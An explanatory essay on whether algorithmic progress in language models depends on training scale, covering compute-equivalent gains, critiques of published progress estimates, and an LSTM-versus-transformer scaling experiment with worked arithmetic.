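# Whether algorithmic progress in AI depends on the scale of training, and what that does to estimates of software progress

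## How software progress is defined and measured

Broadly, developers improve large language models by using more computation in training or by using it more efficiently. Software progress is the second kind of improvement, measured as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. If a result that took 10^24 FLOP last January takes a quarter of that this January, software progress over the year was a factor of four.

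Rates like this are used in forecasts of when AI systems will reach some capability, in arguments about whether automated AI research could accelerate itself, and in proposals to cap the size of training runs. Most published rates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in every run, large or small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption and concludes that two of the most important innovations of the past decade save far more in large runs than in small ones. If this is right, a rate measured among the largest models is a poor guide to progress for an academic group with a small cluster, and equally poor for a future in which compute stops growing. The rate also becomes ambiguous, because two people can compare the same pair of methods at the same budget and correctly report gains of 500-fold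 and 120-fold.

The basic measure of software progress comes from computer science, where researchers judge a sorting algorithm by how much work it needs to finish a fixed job. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied it to machine learning. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the target and trained later architectures until each one reached it. By 2019, the most efficient architecture needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. They measured compute because gains in accuracy are hard to compare. A rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is a far bigger achievement than a rise from 89% to 94%.

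### The scaling curve

Researchers usually measure the performance of language models by their pre-training loss. Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is about 14%.

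Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their losses as a sum of a constant, a term that shrinks as the model gets more parameters (its adjustable numbers), and a term that shrinks as it trains on more tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. At the best split the two shrinking terms stay in a fixed proportion and fall as the same power of compute, which reduces the whole formula to one curve:

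L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L is the loss that the best split achieves. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. The coefficient A scales the reducible loss, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

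With their fitted constants, E is 1.69, α comes to about 0.154 and A to about 1,070. The curve gives a loss of 2.33 at 10^21 FLOP, 2.14 at 10^22 and 2.00 at 10^23. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 30%, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it from the fit. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates between 1.68 and 2.01 for broadly similar web text. The treatment of E also affects the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds one that applies only to the reducible loss, while a plain power law fitted to the same points gives an exponent of about 0.05. Exponents from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used similar text, the same tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into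 tokens) and the same treatment of E.

### Shifts and changes of slope

With E subtracted and both axes on logarithmic scales, the curve is a straight line with slope −α. The form also applies beyond web text. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fitted it to small models that predict chess moves and image data.

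A new method can lower A and leave α unchanged. Its line then runs parallel to the old one, and the old method needs more compute by the same factor at every scale, (A_old/A_new)^(1/α). Because α is small, a slight difference in loss can correspond to a sizeable saving. Muon and Shampoo, two newer optimizers (rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training), need 1.3 to 1.4 times less compute than the standard AdamW, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. The exponents are near 0.05 for all of them, so a 1.35-fold saving corresponds to a loss only 1.5% lower. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for its new architecture and a competing mixture-of-experts model (a design that activates only part of the network for each token). Their fitted exponents agree to three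 digits, and the saving stays between 1.13 and 1.29 times over four scales, with no trend.

A new method can also raise α. The lines then fan out, and the saving grows with every increase in compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports better exponents for two changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, together with savings that rise with scale. If both methods share the same E, a new model with budget C matches an old one whose budget is larger by the factor

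(A_old/A_new)^(1/α_old) · C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

The second part disappears only when the exponents are equal. An improvement is scale-independent if its saving is the same at every amount of compute, and scale-dependent if the saving grows or shrinks as compute increases. The simplest form of scale dependence is a change of slope, but a curve can also bend, or a method can help only beyond a certain size.

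### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an old method needs more compute than a new one to reach the same performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate it. One model is trained with compute C by the old method, and another with the same C and the improvement. If the old method would need an estimated compute C′ to match the improved model's performance, the gain is C′/C.

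Both methods should use compute as efficiently as possible, or the ratio partly measures waste. For example, AlexNet had nearly finished learning after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Hernandez and Brown point out that stopping there would have lowered its accuracy only from 79.1% to 78.8%, but would have reduced the factor of 44 to 30.

One good measurement is enough to establish the gain from a scale-independent improvement. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates how scale-dependent improvements differ. A scale-independent method that saves a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP still saves a factor of 2 at 10^25, while a scale-dependent one might save a factor of 2 at the first budget and 1,000 at the second. Any single multiplier for the scale-dependent method therefore describes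 its gain at only one level of compute, and only tests at several scales can show how the gain changes.

Evaluating the function at a point requires fixing a compute budget, either the new method's or the old method's. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's budget and ask how much compute the old method would need to catch up. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a change to the way transformers encode the position of words, reports efficiency gains in the same form. Gundlach and colleagues fix the old method's budget and define f(C) so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* instead fixes the loss that both methods reach and derives both budgets from it. These approaches give the same number only when the two methods' scaling lines are parallel.

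### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest when a capability score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this form, with slope k and intercept b. For its main estimate, the paper assumes that progress changes b, which shifts the line. An appendix covers the case where progress changes k instead.

Suppose that an old method and a new one both score 0 at 10^15 FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 point to the old method's score and 1.3 points to the new one's. At 10^18 FLOP, the new method scores 3.9. The old method would need 10^18.9 FLOP to match it, so the gain is a factor of 10^0.9, or about 8. At 10^24 FLOP, the new method scores 11.7, and the gain is a factor of 10^2.7, or about 500.

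With the old model's budget held at 10^24 FLOP, the old method scores 9. The new method reaches that score after 9/1.3, or about 6.9, tenfold increases in compute. That is 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a gain of about 120 times.

| Budget held fixed | Score both reach | Old method needs (FLOP) | New method needs (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model's, 10^18 | 3.9 | 7.9 × 10^18 | 10^18 | about 8 |
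| Old model's, 10^18 | 3.0 | 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^17 | about 5 |
| New model's, 10^24 | 11.7 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 10^24 | about 500 |
| Old model's, 10^24 | 9.0 | 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^21 | about 120 |

The gains of 500 and 120 come from comparing the same two lines at different performance levels. The gain is 500 at 11.7 points, where the old method is far behind, and 120 at 9 points, where the gap is narrower. Both comparisons can be described as "at 10^24 FLOP", so every quoted gain should be reported with the compute budget and the method that budget refers to.

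The two sides also require different experiments. Holding the new model's compute budget fixed at the frontier usually means extrapolating the old method to a run that nobody has made, in this case one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Holding the old model's budget fixed requires only a smaller run of the new method, provided that a large run of the old one exists. If the old method levels off below the target performance, no amount of compute lets it catch up, and the gain is undefined. Hernandez and Brown warn that for capabilities no earlier system had, the ratio can be enormous without meaning much, and they advise looking at the whole scaling curve.

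The example also shows that a gain can grow without further invention. If researchers adopt the new method at 10^18 FLOP and then only increase compute, its measured advantage over the old method grows from 8 to 500.

### Algorithms, data and post-training

Software progress includes better training data as well as better algorithms, because better training text also lets a smaller run reach a given capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, suspects that most software progress may come from data. Strictly, algorithmic progress is only the part that comes from architectures, optimizers and training recipes, but many papers use the term for the total. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a rate from the results of about 230 published models, so its figure for algorithmic progress may include improvements in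 training text between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues train all their models on a single web corpus, which keeps changes in data out of their experiments.

The two are hard to separate using loss, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer. A lower loss on a cleaner corpus may only mean that the corpus is easier to predict. To credit a gain to data, one has to test the models on the same text or on capability benchmarks.

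Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a further problem. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A laboratory whose best model took 10^25 FLOP to train can use distillation to reproduce that model's abilities with much less compute, but it cannot expect to surpass them by using another 10^25 FLOP for distillation.

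Developers also improve models after pre-training, by fine-tuning them on selected examples, rewarding good answers through reinforcement learning, or giving them tools. Researchers can express these improvements as compute-equivalent gains too, using benchmark scores instead of loss. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

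The figure varies greatly with the task. OpenAI's fine-tuning of InstructGPT on human examples and preferences improved its ability to follow instructions by the equivalent of more than 3,900 times the compute, but produced no gain on many other language benchmarks. Some enhancements also make a model 100 or even 200 times as expensive to run, which a ratio of training budgets doesn't include. Ho and colleagues exclude post-training. Other estimates capture only part of it because, as Epoch AI notes, there is little public data on how much compute it uses.

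### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference algorithm, the older method used as a baseline. It is the amount of compute the baseline would need to match a modern run. In the worked example, a run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method has a gain of 500, so its effective compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The gain has to be the one at the new model's budget. Multiplying by 120 instead would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, at which the old method scores 11.1, below the new model's 11.7.

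Forecasters use effective compute because it combines several trends in one number. Spending and hardware prices determine how many operations a developer can afford, and software determines how much capability each operation yields, so the growth factors multiply. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while efficiency at AlexNet's level improved 25-fold, and took the product, 7.5 million, as the growth in effective compute. This calculation applies a gain measured on a small 2012 task to the largest runs of 2018, and they call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the conventional model as capability = A·T, where T is training compute and A is the state of algorithms, inferred from the growth in capability that T doesn't explain. It contrasts this with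 an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Capability then stalls once T stops growing, however good the algorithms become, and a forecaster who projects A and T separately will not predict the stall.

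## How published estimates come to assume that gains do not depend on scale

Nobody can observe the state of algorithms directly, so researchers infer its growth from trained models. Epoch AI notes that this requires a dataset with each model's training compute, release date and a measure of its capability. Researchers work out how much of the growth in capability came from extra compute, count the rest as software progress, and convert it into a compute saving.

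Suppose that capability rises by s a year, the logarithm of compute rises by g, and the scaling curve has slope k. The annual saving in compute, also as a logarithm, is then (s − k·g)/k. If k is too low, too much of the capability growth is left unexplained by compute, and each unexplained point is then converted into too much compute. Most published estimates use a single k for all dates, which assumes that gains do not depend on scale.

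### A yearly multiplier on parameters and data

Later estimates usually take the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues as their point of comparison. It starts from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Ho and colleagues then assume that better algorithms make every parameter and every token count for more each year. They multiply N by e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D by e^(d(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are constant annual rates. Training compute is proportional to N·D, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(n + d) a year. That factor doesn't depend on N or D, so a year of progress reduces the compute needed by the same proportion for a run of 10^17 FLOP as for one of 10^25 FLOP. The equation implies this whatever data it is fitted to.

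The model is fit to the losses of the roughly 230 models on three standard text collections, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 (both made up of Wikipedia articles) and Penn Treebank. The compute needed to reach a given loss is estimated to halve every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 per year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. According to Epoch AI, the interval widens to between 1.5 and 64 with updated data. Neither n nor d differs significantly from zero on its own, and only their sum is reasonably stable.

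Ho and colleagues checked whether the exponents α and β had changed. They compared about 90 specifications of the formula by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each specification to the remaining models, and predicting the loss of the one left out. The table gives the lowest average squared error for each relevant form.

| What the formula allows to change | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Yearly multipliers only (the preferred form) | 0.0486 |
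| Yearly multipliers and drifting exponents | 0.0486 |
| Yearly multipliers, and separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 |
| Drifting exponents only | 0.0630 |
| Nothing (no software progress) | 0.0631 |

They concluded that changes in the exponents were negligible. When a model allowed both kinds of progress, the yearly multipliers accounted for most of the gain, and a model with only drifting exponents predicted no better than one with no progress at all. But the tie in the first two rows shows only that drifting exponents aren't needed to explain the data, which doesn't rule them out.

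The test of drift also depends on how the formula counts years. The formula adds to each exponent a rate multiplied by the logarithm of the year, and the fitted rates were around 0.001 to 0.01. If the year is the calendar year, its logarithm rises by only 0.0055 between 2012 and 2023, so a rate of 0.01 moves an exponent by less than 0.0001. The formula would then be almost the same as one with no progress. If the count instead starts at 1 in 2012, the same rate moves the exponent by about 0.025, more than half the fitted data exponent of 0.040. Either way, the small fitted rates are weak evidence that the exponents did not change.

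The form with separate exponents for transformers avoids this problem, but its predictions were slightly worse than those of the preferred form. This is some evidence against a large difference in slope within this dataset, though many of the early models were trained only on the benchmarks' own small training sets.

Ho and colleagues separately estimated the compute-equivalent gain from the transformer as 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP and 6.6 at 10^22. The similarity of these figures is weak evidence that the gain is independent of scale, because the calculation multiplies the transformer's whole loss by one fitted constant, which reduces the loss by the same proportion at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and the older LSTM networks at several sizes and found that the gain grows with compute.

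The rate of progress estimated by Ho and colleagues implies a saving in compute of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but they acknowledge that they observed no saving as large as 10,000 times in their data. They also warn that recent innovations may do little in small models, and that compute and algorithms improved together, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

### One slope for benchmark scores

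*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with a general capability score. It combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, assigning each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, so that a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The paper then fits the straight line from the worked example, S = k·ln C + b, and counts a rise in b as software progress. To measure k separately from software improvements, it uses families of models that share a training recipe. Only three families have enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their slopes are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which average 0.168. With that slope, b rises by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each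 year.

The estimate depends heavily on the slope used. Llama 2's slope gives a factor of 4 per year, and Llama 3.1's gives 20. Including the statistical uncertainty for each family widens the range to 1 to 50.

Other methods in the same paper give different central estimates. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gives 20× per year (interval 7× to 40×). Comparing models directly within narrow bands of capability gives a median of about 10×, but estimates for individual bands range from 2× to 400×. Fitting the slope k to all models, regardless of recipe, raises k to 0.22 and lowers the estimate to around 3×. The paper considers this slope too high because later models have both more compute and better software, so a line fitted to all of them attributes some of the gains from software to compute.

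*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its most important weakness is that progress might change k, and compute requirements might then fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. It assumes scale independence because it lacks the data to test the alternative. Its three slopes can't settle the question. Llama 3.1, the newest family, has the lowest slope, which is the opposite of what a steepening curve would produce, but the paper questions the Llama 3.1 result.

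### How a steeper line becomes annual progress

Now suppose the slope does rise, as in the earlier worked example, where the old method gains 1 point for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^15 FLOP and the new method gains 1.3. Suppose also that the largest training runs grow from 10^18 FLOP with the old method to 10^24 with the new one over ten years. This is about fourfold a year, close to the historical trend. The frontier score then rises from 3 to 11.7, or 0.87 points a year.

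An analyst who sees only the frontier has to choose a slope:

| Slope used | Points a year from compute | Points a year left over | Apparent progress a year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (old method) | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.9 times | 500 times |
| 1.15 (average) | 0.69 | 0.18 | 1.4 times | 37 times |
| 1.3 (new method) | 0.78 | 0.09 | 1.2 times | 5 times |

For the same history, the total gain is 500 at the new model's budget of 10^24 FLOP and 5 at the old model's budget of 10^18 FLOP. The average slope gives 37, which is wrong at both budgets.

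The algebra shows where the leftover comes from. Let x be the number of tenfold increases in compute above the point where the two lines cross. If the slope rises from k₀ to k₁ while the frontier moves from x₀ to x₁, the rise in the score is

k₁x₁ − k₀x₀ = k̄(x₁ − x₀) + x̄(k₁ − k₀)

where k̄ and x̄ are the averages of the starting and final values. The analyst with the average slope attributes the first term to compute. The second term is the tilt multiplied by the average distance from the crossing point, and divided by the number of years it becomes annual software progress. An identical change of slope therefore looks like faster progress in a sample of larger models.

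The timing can be just as misleading. The gain can rise from 8 to 500 without any further invention, but if that rise takes ten years, it looks like progress of 1.5 times a year when measured against the old slope. Forethought describes a reference algorithm A and a single scale-dependent successor, whose growing lead over A is mistaken for a series of further inventions.

The frontier rate can still be a fair description of the frontier. If the question is how much compute the old method would need to match today's largest run, 500 is the right figure, and the old slope gives it.

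### Why frontier models cannot separate the two

Frontier models released at about the same time use roughly the same amount of compute, so their scores over time fit two accounts equally well. An analyst can match each year's scores by shifting the line that relates score to compute without changing its slope, which implies that gains don't depend on scale, or by tilting the line around a fixed point, which implies that they do. Adding more frontier models doesn't show which account is right, because they follow the same path through date and compute.

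To tell the accounts apart, a researcher needs models from at least two years, trained with very different amounts of compute within each year. The researcher can then estimate each year's slope and check whether it changed.

A rough calculation shows how much data it would take to detect a change in the slope of capability against compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds an average slope of 0.39 capability points per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the slope rises by 30% between two years, and models with the same date and compute differ in capability with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, or half a year of progress at the paper's rate. With ten models in each year, compute would have to be spread evenly over about four orders of magnitude within each year for the change to be twice its standard error. With a spread of only one order of magnitude, each year would need about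 160 models. For comparison, training compute at the frontier grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year.

The paper contains a small version of this test. It groups models with about the same training compute and measures how fast capability rises over time in each group. If algorithmic gains grew with scale, capability should rise faster in the groups with more compute. The estimates run from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year for groups between about 10^23 and 10^26.7 FLOP, with high values at both ends of the compute range and no steady trend. Most groups have fewer than ten models, and the paper draws no conclusion about scale dependence from them.

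### The cheapest model at a fixed capability

Another way to estimate progress is to choose a capability level and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls, which doesn't require assuming a slope. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, did this with Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, he took every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of compute over time.

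| Index threshold | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 times |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 times |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 times |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 times |
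| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 times |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11 times |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6 times |

The median is 16 times a year. The geometric mean, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, is 57, which he rounds to 60. He gave no weight to thresholds of 50 and above. Without the threshold at 45, the same weights give a mean of about 25.

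Scher calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because later developers can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know the result is possible. His capability scores also include gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues excluded.

The method measures progress using smaller and smaller training runs. Each line starts with the first model to reach the threshold, often a very large one, and each later point must be a model that reached it with less compute than the one before. If the compute required falls 16-fold a year, the line drops from 10^25 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22 in two years. If an innovation helps most in large runs, the later points show its effect in smaller runs, where it helps less. In the worked example, this method gives a gain of 120, although the gain for a new run of 10^24 FLOP is 500.

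Still, comparing thresholds could reveal scale dependence. To reach a score S on a line with slope k, a model needs S/k tenfold increases in compute above the crossing point. A rise in k shrinks that number by the same proportion for every S, so the compute saving in orders of magnitude is proportional to S. In the worked example, the saving is a factor of 5 for a score of 3, 24 for a score of 6 and 120 for a score of 9. A scale-independent improvement would give the same factor for all three. If gains depend on scale, the compute required should therefore fall faster at higher thresholds over the same period.

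Scher's results show no such pattern, but they are a poor test of it. The low thresholds start in 2023 and the high ones in 2025, so a difference between them could just as well reflect a change in the pace of progress. The capability bands in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* don't show it either. The fastest rates, 300 and 400 times a year, are in the middle of the range, and the rate in the two highest bands is 2 times a year. Ho and colleagues tried the same approach with losses and got halving times of 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM and 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2, although these two levels overlap. Estimates this noisy would not reveal a moderate gradient.

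Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued in the comments on Scher's post that the spread of the estimates shows the method is unreliable. By construction, the estimates can't fall below 1, yet they reach 10^16 when Grok 4 is included. Epoch AI gives an example of how such large estimates arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that saving repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

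Shah also suggested that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result, because later models could easily improve on their efficiency. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted figure fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew the claim, but noted that removing so few data points had changed the weighted figure a good deal.

His other objections are harder to answer. Catch-up looks faster than it is because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use.

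Shah and Scher ended up closer than their argument suggests. Shah agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up, and predicted a roughly 13-fold fall for one capability level over the year to September 2026. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. For scale dependence, the medians are more useful than the headline figure of 60, but even they give little information about what happens at a fixed large budget.

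### Laboratories of unequal quality

The dataset of Ho and colleagues covers a wide range of compute, with about 80% of the models whose compute is known falling between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. But different groups trained the small models and the large ones, and Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the study assumes all groups in a given year had equally good algorithms. This objection would apply even if no improvement depended on scale.

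Laboratories may choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If better laboratories also train on more data, a regression attributes some of their skill to the extra data, so it overestimates the slope for data and underestimates the rate of progress. Both errors reverse if better laboratories use less data because they don't need as much.

Whitfill derives the size of the error for a simplified case in which parameters are unlimited and the irreducible loss is zero. His result reduces to

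measured rate = (d − r·g)/(1 + r)

Here d is the true annual growth in data efficiency and g is the annual growth in dataset size, both in logarithms. The term r is the covariance between a laboratory's unobserved quality and its log dataset size, divided by the variance in log dataset size after removing the trend over time. A positive r lowers the measured rate, while a value between −1 and 0 raises it.

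Either sign is plausible. A company with an excellent data operation may also have excellent algorithms. But a company whose algorithms let it train the leading model on a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a larger one.

To see how much this could matter, Whitfill simulated losses using the study's actual dataset sizes and dates, with true progress set at 45% a year. Estimated progress was 16.5% a year when the correlation between quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that these figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

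His larger number comes from comparing exponents. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The measured rate has β in its denominator, so a first-pass correction makes progress about nine times slower. This factor divides the exponential growth rate, not the yearly multiple. Applied to the whole estimate, it would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, which lowers progress from 2.7 times a year to about 1.1.

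Selection alone can't explain a gap that large. For it to reduce a true exponent of 0.37 to a fitted one of 0.04, r would have to be about −0.89. Whitfill's formula would then make true progress negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and his simulation results imply that they grew about 2.6-fold.

A more likely cause of the difference in exponents is the irreducible loss. The experiments subtract it before fitting the exponent, while Ho and colleagues leave it out. Omitting it shrinks the exponent and the time trend in roughly the same proportion, so the ratio between them changes much less. Ho and colleagues doubted this explanation because adding an irreducible loss hardly changed their exponents. However, their fitted value for WikiText-103 was zero, so they did not test a value near the 1.69 nats that Hoffmann and colleagues found for web text. Whitfill himself says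 that the exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection. The simulated errors, a factor of two or three in either direction, are a better guide to the possible error in the estimates than the factor of nine.

Selection also complicates the search for scale dependence. If large runs in one year do better than an old scaling curve predicts, the new methods may scale better, or the better laboratories may be doing the larger runs. Comparing models across a wide range of compute can't separate these explanations unless the same laboratory trained the models with the same recipe.

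### Ho's response

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, answered the two criticisms in Epoch AI's newsletter. He accepts that quality is not equal across laboratories, as had been assumed, and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". On scale dependence, he says that statistical models mostly assume there is none, and that there is too little good data to identify it by fitting lines through the AI models that used the least training compute.

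He still thinks software progress is several-fold a year. His best guess, counting post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Part of his case is that estimates from different methods all show fast progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three halving times that agree even more closely: 8 months from Ho and colleagues, 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and about 7.5 months from a study of falling prices.

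This agreement is reassuring about the rough speed of progress, but it doesn't show whether progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Scher both use Epoch AI's compute estimates, and all of these figures cover years when training compute was growing quickly, so a steepening curve would raise them together.

Ho's case study is more direct because it compares two models trained with about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and growth in compute can't have produced that improvement. Ho estimates that it corresponds to a 2- to 5-fold reduction each year in the compute needed to reach a given score. That estimate still relies on how MMLU scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models, and one pair of models shows the gain at only one level of compute.

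He also points out that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. Methods already in use that steepen the scaling curve can't explain this, because their advantage grows only with compute. Ho suspects that better data was responsible. New methods that steepen the curve further would also raise capability at constant compute, so the observation is compatible with scale dependence, but it counts against the idea that old innovations and growing compute budgets explain all the progress.

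Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the algorithm or the compute themselves. Experiments would also break the link between date and compute, since a researcher can train methods from 2012 and 2025 today, at any size the budget allows. If only observational data are available, Whitfill suggests looking for something that changed laboratories' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

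## Testing for a change of slope: the LSTM and Transformer experiment

The clearest candidate for a change of slope is language modelling's move from LSTMs to transformers around 2017. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in an internal state of fixed size. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and uses a mechanism called attention to compute, at each position, which of them matter for predicting the next one. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes on the same text and fitted a scaling curve to each. They chose the architectures and compute budgets themselves, so neither a model's date nor the quality of its laboratory can explain a difference between the curves.

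Gundlach and colleagues have revised their paper's headline number. The first version, from November 2025, put the combined gain from the innovations it studied at 6,930 times by 2023. The current version puts it at 3,360 times, but the abstract published for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives 6,930.

### What they trained

All the models were trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with the same tokenizer. The width of a network is the number of values it uses to represent each token. Transformer widths ranged from 32 to 256 and LSTM widths from 32 to 384. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million, both tiny by current standards. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

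The transformers had one layer for every 16 units of width, up to 16 layers in the largest, while the LSTMs had one layer at every size.

The researchers tuned the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step, separately for each family. In short trial runs, they tried eight rates at each of 11 widths and estimated the best one for each width by fitting a parabola to the losses. They then fitted a power law that predicts the best rate from model size. Without separate tuning, a learning rate that happened to suit transformers could have produced a gap by itself. The trials stopped at width 256, so the LSTMs wider than that ran with extrapolated rates.

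The LSTM follows a 2017 recipe by Melis and colleagues, one of the strongest from before the transformer, but omits its dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network so that it doesn't memorise a small dataset. It is unnecessary with plentiful web text, and removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

Each run used 40 training tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that every model trained past its most efficient point. On a plot of loss against compute for all the runs in a family, the lower edge of the curves shows the best loss at each compute budget. The researchers subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to that edge. Points from the middle of a run come before the learning rate has finished falling, so their loss is probably slightly higher than that of a run planned to end there, which should affect both families.

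| Model | Coefficient A | Exponent α | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 0.999 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 0.998 |
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 0.980 |

The 2017-style transformer lacks four later refinements, yet its exponent is close to that of the modern transformer. Most of the change of slope therefore came with the transformer itself.

### From two lines to a gain

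To find the compute that a model needs for a given reducible loss ℓ (the loss minus 1.9), one inverts its power law:

C = (A/ℓ)^(1/α)

At a loss of 5.3 nats, the reducible loss is 3.4. The modern transformer needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, to reach it. The LSTM needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10^15, so the gain is about 7. At a loss of 4.4, the reducible loss is 2.5. The transformer then needs 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM 8.4 × 10^17, so the gain is about 25. The paper reports gains of 7.9 and 29. Rounding in the published exponents can account for the difference, because a small change in α makes a large change in a number raised to the power 1/α.

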